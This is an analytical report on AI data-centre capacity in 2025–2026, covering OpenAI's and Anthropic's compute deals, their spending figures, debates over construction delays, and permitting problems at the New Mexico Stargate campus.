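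OpenAI has not ruled out owning data centres later. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) said in July that the company could "own, partner, or buy", depending on what made economic sense. In November OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity at future American campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026).

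OpenAI needs chips sooner than the big campuses can supply them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts. If that is IT power, 30 megawatts would run about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, and OpenAI would need at least 33 such sites to add a gigawatt. *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the company was discussing in November whether to revise its 2027 capacity plans after the US elections.

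### The Ohio campus and Nvidia's guarantee

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI agreed to its largest single lease, a 20-year rental of a campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant in Ohio. The campus is separate from the Lordstown project. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will build and own it, supported by at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, put the cost of the power plant at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion, but OpenAI gave no price for the data centres.

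If fully built, this lease alone would match Stargate's original 10 gigawatts, but it will add little before the original deadline. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

The value of the 20-year lease depends on OpenAI's ability to pay, so SB Energy also has a guarantee from Nvidia for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any loss in value, up to $105 billion. Nvidia is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

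Four days after OpenAI announced the lease, Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion but cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. The smaller guarantee covers a first phase of roughly 5 gigawatts, and the parties will consider financing the rest later.

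Nvidia appears to have reduced how much of the site it would cover, but not the amount per gigawatt. The original plan was $250 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $25 billion per gigawatt, and $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts is almost the same rate. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought the original plan had made Nvidia's investors nervous. Only about half the Ohio campus now has Nvidia's support, and the other half still needs someone to finance it.

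### The first gigawatt under Nvidia's letter of intent

Under a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia originally planned to invest $100 billion directly in OpenAI, in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026 and would use Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. According to Goldman, Altman told reporters at Abilene that the financing mattered more than the new sites, because OpenAI could pay for chips over time as its revenue came in.

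By early December 2026, that first gigawatt had almost certainly not arrived at any of the Stargate sites. Abilene uses Blackwell chips. Shackelford County has no chips, the New Mexico site was still under construction in September, and Milam County was due to have only its first building by October. The Wisconsin and Michigan campuses were at the foundation stage in the spring. Ohio's first capacity is due in 2028.

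OpenAI could be renting Vera Rubin systems from other cloud companies. But a full gigawatt of IT power would be more than half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, and if OpenAI were about to receive that much, it would have had less reason to look for 20-megawatt sites in September. OpenAI and Nvidia will probably miss the date, unless they count the start of a deployment instead of a complete gigawatt.

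The investment changed too. Huang had already said that the $100 billion was never a commitment. In February 2026, Nvidia was close to investing $30 billion as part of a larger funding round, according to *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026), a Manila Times story based on Reuters reporting.

### Why the spending totals differ

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's compute plans would cost $1 trillion, $1.4 trillion, $600 billion or $665 billion. The last two figures appeared in the same month, one as an apparent cut and the other as an increase. Most of the confusion arises because the figures cover different periods and kinds of cost.

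| Total | Years | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $1 trillion (October 2025) | Not stated | Over 20 GW of deals, at OpenAI's cost per gigawatt |
| About $1.4 trillion (October and November 2025) | Eight years, so to about 2033 | Infrastructure commitments, about 30 GW |
| About $600 billion (February 2026) | Through 2030 | OpenAI's planned spending on compute |
| $665 billion, up from $450 billion (February 2026) | Through 2030 | The cost of training and running its AI |

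The trillion-dollar figure was the least solid. The Decoder described it as signed contracts with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave for more than 20 gigawatts, at about $50 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia accounts for 10 of those gigawatts, AMD for 6 and Oracle for 4.5, so about half of the total rested on Nvidia's non-binding letter of intent. Some of the capacity may also be counted twice, because Oracle fills its data centres for OpenAI with Nvidia chips.

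In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman described plans for 30 gigawatts at a cost of $1.4 trillion, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan* (2025). *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR* (Bort, 2025) quotes his 6 November post on X, in which he wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years". The total works out at $47 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the full cost of building and equipping a site, so it probably includes money that Oracle, SoftBank and others will spend first and recover from OpenAI over many years.

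Published lists of deals mix several kinds of cost. The investor Tunguz put OpenAI's commitments for 2025 to 2035 at $1.15 trillion. He counts $90 billion for 6 gigawatts from AMD, or $15 billion per gigawatt, which can cover only AMD's hardware. He also counts $300 billion for Oracle's cloud services from 2027 to 2031, which includes the use of buildings and power as well as chips. Fortune (2025) reported two other large agreements, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. The four agreements add up to $678 billion, less than half of Altman's total.

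In February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) compares this with the previous figure of $1.4 trillion. The new total is less than half the earlier one partly because it stops three years sooner. OpenAI would spend an average of $120 billion a year through 2030, and would then have to spend another $800 billion, or about $267 billion a year, to reach $1.4 trillion by 2033. The later rate would use up nearly all the revenue it forecast for 2030, so the two totals are compatible only if OpenAI keeps growing quickly after that. OpenAI may also have trimmed its plans, but the published figures don't show by how much.

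The $450 billion and $665 billion figures come from two versions of the same internal forecast. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that OpenAI had raised its revenue forecast by about 27% but expected to burn $111 billion more cash through 2030. The Decoder reported that training accounted for nearly $440 billion, about two-thirds of the $665 billion. Chen linked the increase to OpenAI's failure to secure 10 gigawatts in 2025, but The Decoder more convincingly attributed it to the cost of training and running models growing faster than revenue.

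The $600 billion and $665 billion figures cover nearly the same thing over the same years, so one may be a rounded or slightly later version of the other, though neither report confirms this.

The smaller totals would still pay for a very large fleet because OpenAI rents its capacity, and renting a gigawatt for a year costs far less than the roughly $50 billion needed to build it. Oracle's contract comes to $60 billion a year for up to 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies about $14 billion per gigawatt, if its fleet grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. At those prices, $600 billion would support steady growth from 1.9 gigawatts to between 22 and 25 gigawatts at the end of 2030.

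That is well below the 36 gigawatts that OpenAI was aiming for by the end of the decade, according to an HSBC analysis that Fortune reported in November 2025. HSBC expected OpenAI to need another $207 billion of funding by 2030.

OpenAI also has some freedom to spend less. Friar wrote that the company structures its contracts "with flexibility across providers and hardware types" and commits capital in stages as demand appears. In July, OpenAI added that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead. Most of the contracts' terms are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $1.4 trillion OpenAI would have to pay if demand fell short.

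## Anthropic: a million Amazon chips and a million Google chips

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, depends much less on Nvidia. In October 2025, Amazon said it expected Anthropic to be using more than a million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of the year, and Anthropic and Google announced a deal for up to a million of Google's TPUs. Both suppliers had reasons to publicise large numbers. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, customers for its models and competitors, as *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes.

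### What a million chips means

Epoch AI puts Trainium2's peak 8-bit speed at 1,299 trillion operations a second, about two-thirds of an H100's. Trainium2 draws much less power than an H100, though its wattage is an estimate because Amazon hasn't published it.

| | H100 | Trainium2 | GB200 (per GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 0.66 | 2.53 |
| IT power per chip | 1,453 W | 871 W | 2,090 W |
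| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 690 | 750 | 1,210 |
| A million chips, in H100-equivalents | 1 million | 0.66 million | 2.53 million |

Ironwood, Google's newest TPU at the time of the deal, has about the same rated speed as a GB200, so a million Ironwoods would have nearly four times the computing power of a million Trainium2s.

Peak speed leaves out memory. A large model runs efficiently only if it fits in the combined memory of a group of chips joined by very fast links. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), gives about 6 terabytes for such a group of Trainium2 chips, 14 to 20 for a rack of 72 Blackwells and 49 for a pod of 256 Ironwoods. The eight-GPU Nvidia servers that OpenAI probably used most at the time had at most 1.44 terabytes. So Trainium2 was better suited to large models than its speed suggests.

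### Project Rainier

Amazon announced Project Rainier, a group of Trainium2 data centres for Anthropic, in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. On 29 October 2025 Amazon said it was fully operational with "nearly half a million" chips. That is more than twice the 230,000 GPUs at xAI's Colossus 1, but Rainier had only about a fifth more computing power, with roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents to Colossus 1's 276,000.

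Amazon's post wrongly describes Rainier as "tens of thousands" of UltraServers. Each UltraServer holds 64 chips, so half a million chips would fill only about 7,800. The phrase would be right for the 16-chip servers inside each UltraServer.

The post is also inconsistent about the larger claim. According to its summary, Claude is "now on more than 1 million Trainium2 chips", but in the main text Claude is expected to reach that number by the end of the year. Albergotti (2025) reported the first version in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*. The second is more plausible, because the first would have required another half a million chips outside Rainier.

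The press also disagreed about where the million chips would be. SiliconANGLE (2025) expected them all at one campus, which then had seven buildings and was due to get 23 more. Reuters wrote that Anthropic would use more than a million chips "of the infrastructure", meaning Rainier as a whole, which Albergotti's source placed in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Amazon's main text doesn't limit where the chips are, so any Trainium2 chip running Claude would count, including those that serve Claude to Amazon's own cloud customers.

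| Where the million chips had to be | Best estimate for the end of 2025 | Was the promise kept? |
|---|---|---|
| The Indiana campus | About 700,000 | No, probably about six months late |
| All of Project Rainier | About 1 million, if the Mississippi site counts in full | Too close to call |
| Anywhere at Amazon | Between 0.8 and just over 1 million | Possibly, and at worst less than four months late |

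Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 200,000 more by the middle of 2026. If the added chips were also Trainium2, the campus reached a million chips around then.

Amazon's Mississippi site had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 305,000 chips if all were Trainium2. At least one industry analyst attributes the site to Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks this is likely. Adding Indiana's chips brings the total to 1.02 million, but it falls below a million if Amazon used even a tenth of the Mississippi site for other customers. Any chips in Pennsylvania would raise the total.

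A second method gives a lower estimate of about 820,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's model of Anthropic's fleet, in which Trainium2 accounts for 52% of the power. The plausible range for that share is 35% to 70%, or 550,000 to 1.1 million chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by early 2026, so Anthropic would have needed at least 71% of them to pass a million.

In April 2026 Anthropic said it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips". As worded, Amazon's promise was therefore accurate to within a few months, though readers who expected a million chips at one campus had to wait longer. Amazon was also slow to update its publicity about the site. When it announced a further $5 billion investment in Anthropic that April, it still described Rainier as having nearly half a million chips.

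### Up to a million TPUs

The Google deal is harder to check. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use "up to one million TPUs", in an expansion worth tens of billions of dollars. "Up to" sets a maximum, so the statement would remain true if Anthropic used only 200,000. The announcement gave no date for reaching the full million. If all million were Ironwoods, they would equal about two-thirds of Google's TPU fleet at the end of 2025.

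The testable claim is Anthropic's expectation that the deal would bring "well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026". Neither company appears to have published a count of the TPUs delivered since. The closest evidence comes from the loans that paid for some of Anthropic's TPUs.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which Anthropic agreed to lease for five years. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the racks and repays the loans from Anthropic's rent. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, covers most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt with this protection, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that lacks it and ranks last for repayment.

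The lenders pay as racks arrive, so the payment schedule roughly shows when racks will be delivered. The first racks were being installed by August 2026. The lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion, 70% of the total, by summer 2027. If they pay at a steady rate, roughly a third of the racks would be in place at the end of 2026, with a capacity of perhaps 0.4 gigawatts.

That would fall well short of the October forecast. However, Epoch AI doesn't say whether these racks belong to the October deal, and Anthropic also rents TPUs in Google's own data centres, which could make up the difference. On the public evidence, Anthropic had received some of the promised capacity by late 2026, but probably not the forecast "well over a gigawatt" unless Google supplied most of it from its own sites.

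The racks also need buildings, and investors lent $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power before construction began. Fluidstack, a data-centre company, will lease the sites for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of Anthropic's own dedicated sites opened in 2026. That is progress, but one open site doesn't show that a gigawatt is running.

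### Anthropic's fleet and a rival's memo

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents, starts with power:

Anthropic's fleet = 1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt = 1.19 million

The second number is an average of Trainium2, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Anthropic's other chips, at 977. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

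The power figure matters much more. Anthropic had not published one, so Epoch AI relied on the 1.4 gigawatts given in OpenAI's memo to investors. Quartz (2026) reported that the memo cited an analysis suggesting that Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model because it was short of capacity. When reporters asked for comment, Anthropic pointed them to its new deal with Google and Broadcom. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* presented OpenAI's figure as Anthropic's own.

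OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's power may be too high, even though OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small. It puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the draft S-1 Reuters saw in September put Anthropic's 2025 compute and infrastructure expenses at $7.33 billion. Using that number raises the spending ratio only to 45%.

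Anthropic's later accounts explain much of the gap. Its compute expenses were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. The remaining $3.3 billion, for the first quarter, is equivalent to $13.2 billion a year, 80% above the 2025 average. Spread over 1.19 million H100-equivalents, that is about $1.27 an hour each. Epoch AI's range for long-term cloud contracts in 2025 was $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, and Anthropic's Amazon and Google chips should cost less than Nvidia's. So the memo's figure fits Anthropic's spending if, as seems likely, much of the capacity arrived late in 2025.

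The Indiana and Mississippi sites together gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it also rented many TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A total of around a million is therefore credible even without the memo, although the central estimate still comes from the memo.

### The supply agreements of 2026

The memo also forecast that Anthropic would have seven to eight gigawatts before the end of 2027. Anthropic has since signed contracts that could support such growth.

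| Supplier | Capacity announced | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | With Broadcom, about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | None given in the filing's payment terms | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 at first | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |

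The minimums for the first three suppliers come from the amended S-1 of 2 November, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, with the first due to run in 2027.

Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon probably covers far less than the deal's maximum of 5 gigawatts. The minimum is $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year. Owning a gigawatt of GB200s costs about $8.5 billion a year, and OpenAI pays Oracle about $13 billion a year to rent one. At those rates, the minimum pays for roughly 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts on average, or about a fifth of the maximum. Trainium is probably cheaper, so the money may buy more capacity, but Anthropic could meet its obligation without ever using 5 gigawatts.

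The "nearly 1 GW" due in 2026 is a firmer promise. It must mean new capacity, because the million Trainium2 chips Anthropic was already using drew about 0.87 gigawatts. Epoch AI's estimates for the Indiana campus rose by about 430 megawatts, from just over 600 in late 2025 to 1,037 in November 2026, and some of that increase came before the April agreement. More than half of the promised gigawatt would therefore have to come from Amazon's other sites, and there is no public confirmation that it has.

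The deal with Google and Broadcom has more money behind it than its vague announcement suggested. Dina reports about $161 billion of equipment leases linked to Broadcom. Investors lent $34.5 billion for roughly the first gigawatt, and at that rate $161 billion would pay for racks drawing a little under 5 gigawatts. This is close to the first batch plus the 3.5 gigawatts due from 2027, though the leases may include interest and other equipment.

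Press reports have put Anthropic's total commitments at $518 billion, $567 billion and $895 billion. The figures differ partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts between the September draft and the November filing. They also differ in scope, as Forlini's $567 billion includes up to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which the $895 billion excludes. Global Data Center Hub notes that several of the filing's measures overlap and can't simply be added.

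Only $69.8 billion of the $895 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. That is still 77% more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate, so it has contracted for rapid growth in the near term too.

A commitment to pay doesn't guarantee on-time delivery. Anthropic pays for capacity as it receives it, and can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean notes that Microsoft had already told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

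### The chips it rented from SpaceX

Anthropic's quickest gain in computing capacity in 2026 came from chips that no public target had included. In May, Anthropic rented roughly 325,000 GPUs from SpaceX, equivalent to about 520,000 H100s, or 44% of its fleet at the end of 2025. The Indiana campus added less than half as much capacity in the first six months of 2026.

Anthropic needed SpaceX's chips because it had planned for too little demand. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic normally orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it has underestimated its needs in the past, according to the S-1. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026. Orders placed in early 2025 could hardly have allowed for that growth, but SpaceX had working chips to rent.

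The SpaceX arrangement has grown quickly. The first contract, at $1.25 billion a month, was worth about $45 billion over three years. The draft S-1 in September listed up to $84.5 billion of SpaceX capacity, and the public version in October raised that to $120.5 billion. These figures are also maximums, and Dina reports that the agreements are easier to leave than those with the big cloud companies.

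The end-of-2025 estimate, plus the first SpaceX contract and the growth in Indiana, gives Anthropic about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, excluding any new TPUs or later deals. A forecast based only on its announced Amazon and Google targets would have missed more than a quarter of that total. The SpaceX rental did not increase the world's supply of chips, because it moved existing capacity from xAI to Anthropic.

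Buying compute at short notice is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter, about half of its compute bill. Much of that may have been rent paid to SpaceX, since the first contract alone cost $3.75 billion a quarter.

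## How often announced data centres arrive late or shrink

SpaceX could rent chips to Anthropic at short notice in May 2026 because its data centres were already running. Many other developers had little more than an announcement. Several research firms estimated that year how much of the promised capacity would open on time, and their estimates differed sharply.

### The claim that half would be late

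In February 2026 Sightline Climate, a market-intelligence firm, estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year would probably not open by the end of the year. Utility Dive's *Sightline Climate launches PowerStack newsletter* (2026) reports that the estimate was based on 777 sites above 50 megawatts that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 projects, with at least 16 gigawatts of capacity, were due in 2026. Builders had started on only about 5 gigawatts, and a large site usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* adds that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed a source of power.

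Delays were similar in 2025. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year ran late and another 10% quietly changed their dates. But OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) quotes Sightline giving the 26% both as a share of projects and as a share of capacity, so it is unclear which the figure measures.

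Data centre capacity can grow faster even when many projects are late. If only half of the 16 gigawatts opened on time, the world would still add 8 gigawatts in 2026. It added a record of nearly 6 in 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

News reports made Sightline's estimate sound more alarming as they repeated it. In April Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, with about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in 2026 under construction. Other outlets then wrote that half of American data centres would be "delayed or cancelled", though Sightline's original estimate covered only delays. TechSpot applied the 30–50% estimate to the United States but used the worldwide totals of 140 projects and 16 gigawatts.

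Other databases also show far more announced than begun:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Share under way |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 31% |
| Sightline, April 2026 | 12 GW due in the US in 2026 | 42% |
| Sightline, April 2026 | 21.5 GW due in 2027 | 29% |
| Wood Mackenzie | 241 GW of disclosed capacity | 33% |
| GlobalData, June 2026 | 583 projects announced in 2025 | 10% |

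The 2027 figures and those from Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, appear in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). GlobalData's figures come from MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026), which rates only 31 of the 526 projects that had not started as highly likely to go ahead. The low share is partly due to timing, since MEED also says that an AI data centre takes two to three years or more to permit, power and build. But 149 projects from 2023 had not started either, despite having had time to do so.

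About 40% of AI data-centre sites were likely to be more than three months late, according to SynMax, which sells analysis of satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* relayed the estimate from a Financial Times report. At a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, crews had cleared six plots by early April, but only one showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building there might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

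OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy all replied that their sites were on schedule, but the two sides may have been using different schedules. Tom's Hardware described the entire 1.4-gigawatt campus as due in late 2026, while the developer had promised only the first building by then, as an empty hall.

### SemiAnalysis's reply

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, published in June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis rejected claims of widespread cancellations. Over six months, the firm's own forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by about 1%, and its forecast for leased data centres had changed by less than 5%.

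They argued that Sightline had missed a lot of construction, since the two largest builders alone had more than 5 gigawatts under way. They also argued that most of the "delayed" capacity had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. The developer Energy Abundance, for example, had announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images showed no work. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned 50 megawatts in Texas for 2026, but some trackers counted its full 1.2 gigawatts as due that year.

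Both sides can be right, because they measure different things. If a newcomer promises a gigawatt for 2026 and fails to deliver it, Sightline's rate of delay rises, but SemiAnalysis's forecast stays the same if SemiAnalysis never believed the promise. Sightline's approach is better for judging announcements, and SemiAnalysis's is better for predicting how much computing power will exist. An unchanged forecast can still be wrong, though, and half the year remained when SemiAnalysis published its reply.

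All three firms also had products to sell. Sightline used its estimate to launch a newsletter. SynMax sells early warnings like the one it gave the Financial Times. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to technology companies and investors, and called its rivals' forecasts "vibe-coded" in a partly paywalled article.

Knuhtsen and colleagues acknowledge that even projects with a customer, a site and money slip. DataOne, building for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December. Its first 50 megawatts took 10 or 11 months instead of four, which is still fast. Core Scientific told investors it would deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, but satellite images that October showed several buildings without cooling.

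### What had opened by late November

A full count for 2026 isn't possible yet, but Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites support SemiAnalysis's account of construction. From the start of the year to the end of November, four campuses (Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus) added about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or about 3 gigawatts of facility power at the average ratio in Epoch AI's database. Sightline had found only 5 gigawatts under construction worldwide, which would leave about 2 gigawatts for all other sites.

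CoreWeave alone probably used a good part of that. Its active power rose by about 0.9 gigawatts between autumn 2025 and mid-2026, leaving it 0.2 gigawatts short of the 1.7 gigawatts it had forecast for the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis had predicted that CoreWeave would meet its forecast.

Some evidence also supports the sceptics. The Shackelford County site still had no chips in November, as SynMax had expected, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents was late. Sightline's estimate that 30–50% of announced capacity would not be ready in 2026 may well be right for the projects on its list, but it would be a poor guide to the largest AI campuses, where the usual problem has been a delay of some months.

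### Epoch AI's forecasts for five sites

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would each reach a gigawatt of facility power. Its later estimates show how well a careful outsider could predict the year ahead:

| Site | Forecast | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | 2–4 months |
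| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Not by 30 November | Over 8 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Not by 30 November | Over 6 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

The three sites that reached a gigawatt did so about three months late on average. The other two had not reached it by 30 November. If they had done so that day, the average delay for all five would be nearly five months, so the true figure will be higher. Prometheus probably won't reach a gigawatt before 2027.

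Fairwater Atlanta may never reach one gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* put its IT power at 636 megawatts in July and gave no projected increase. Facility power is 20–50% higher than IT power across Epoch AI's database, so the site's total is at most about 950 megawatts. Epoch AI had called the site a borderline case from the start, and its forecast may turn out to be wrong about size instead of timing.

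Some of the dates used to score the forecasts are estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts five buildings as operational from 23 March because earlier buildings took about that long to start operating from a similar state. Abilene needs its seventh building to pass a gigawatt, and Oracle has confirmed only six.

Readers can also misunderstand what the forecasts measured. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* described Epoch AI's gigawatt dates as referring to IT power. By that measure, New Carlisle was nine months late, reaching a gigawatt only in October. The newsletter also notes that SemiAnalysis ranked Amazon's project fourth in the race that Epoch AI expected it to win.

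Forecasting a few weeks ahead wasn't much easier. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's next two buildings to start on 21 June and Colossus 2's next stage on 1 July. The New Carlisle buildings started four months late and the Colossus 2 stage two weeks early. Epoch AI also lowered its estimate of the capacity already running at Prometheus. A mid-June copy of its data, *Map & projects*, lists 631 megawatts of IT power there, but Epoch AI later put the site at 471 megawatts at the end of August.

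Epoch AI's longer forecasts have slipped as well. In November 2025, it expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete in September 2027, 22 months later. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* page, updated in July 2026, gives the second quarter of 2028, which was still about 22 months away. Projections of a site's computing capacity can also shrink. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents in October after changing its assumptions about the chips.

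### How long a site takes

Estimates of build times vary mainly because they start from different points. Sightline's estimate of 12 to 18 months covers construction. SemiAnalysis counts from the purchase of land, and by that measure a data centre can take more than four years. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. It usually assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished, but assumes a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place.

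By Epoch AI's dates, New Carlisle took 16 months to start running and 25 to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2, which began with a finished warehouse, took under eight months to start running and at most 16 to reach a gigawatt. Abilene took about two and a half years to reach a gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the gigawatt-scale sites Epoch AI was tracking in January 2026 were expected to reach a gigawatt between just over a year and about 3.6 years after the start of construction.

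A company that announces a gigawatt data centre on empty land for the following year is promising to build faster than xAI did starting from an existing warehouse. As a quick test of less extreme promises, Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as credible once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Ordering equipment early also matters, because the largest manufacturers of transformers and turbines have already sold their next three to four years of production.

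### The New Mexico campus

Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, has land, money and a customer but no approved power. Known locally as Project Jupiter, it is the largest of the seven Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have 1,750 megawatts of IT power. According to Cleanview, the campus will not connect to the grid, so it can't run until its own power plant does.

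The first plan was for two gas plants. A plant of this kind faces a stricter federal review if it can emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year. The applicant asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides. New Mexico's environment department calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and postponed its decision from April to July.

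Oracle dropped the turbines in April and switched to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The switch cut expected nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year, but the fuel cells still needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built.

The pipeline is less than 18 miles long, and the contract required it to open on 15 August 2026. In March the state land office refused to let it cross state land. In April staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission objected that the state's historic-preservation office had not signed off. In May the commission began a full review instead of granting the fast approval the pipeline company had wanted.

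New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the pipeline's route again in July, citing low revenue and environmental concerns (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). By August the pipeline's opening date had moved to February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). In October the state's attorney general called the federal review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

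The fuel cells also needed an air permit, and the date of the permit hearing changed repeatedly. The state first set it for 19 October, then moved it up to 14 September (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). Days after 14 September, the state's Supreme Court rejected two legal challenges and let the process resume (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). In early November, when the finished buildings had no power, the state and the developers jointly asked for another postponement, the first the developers had wanted (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*).

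Oracle told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expected the first power only in 2029. By July, SemiAnalysis was describing a delay of one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), which would mean 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be complete at the end of 2028, an estimate it made by adding a year to a date in a stormwater permit.

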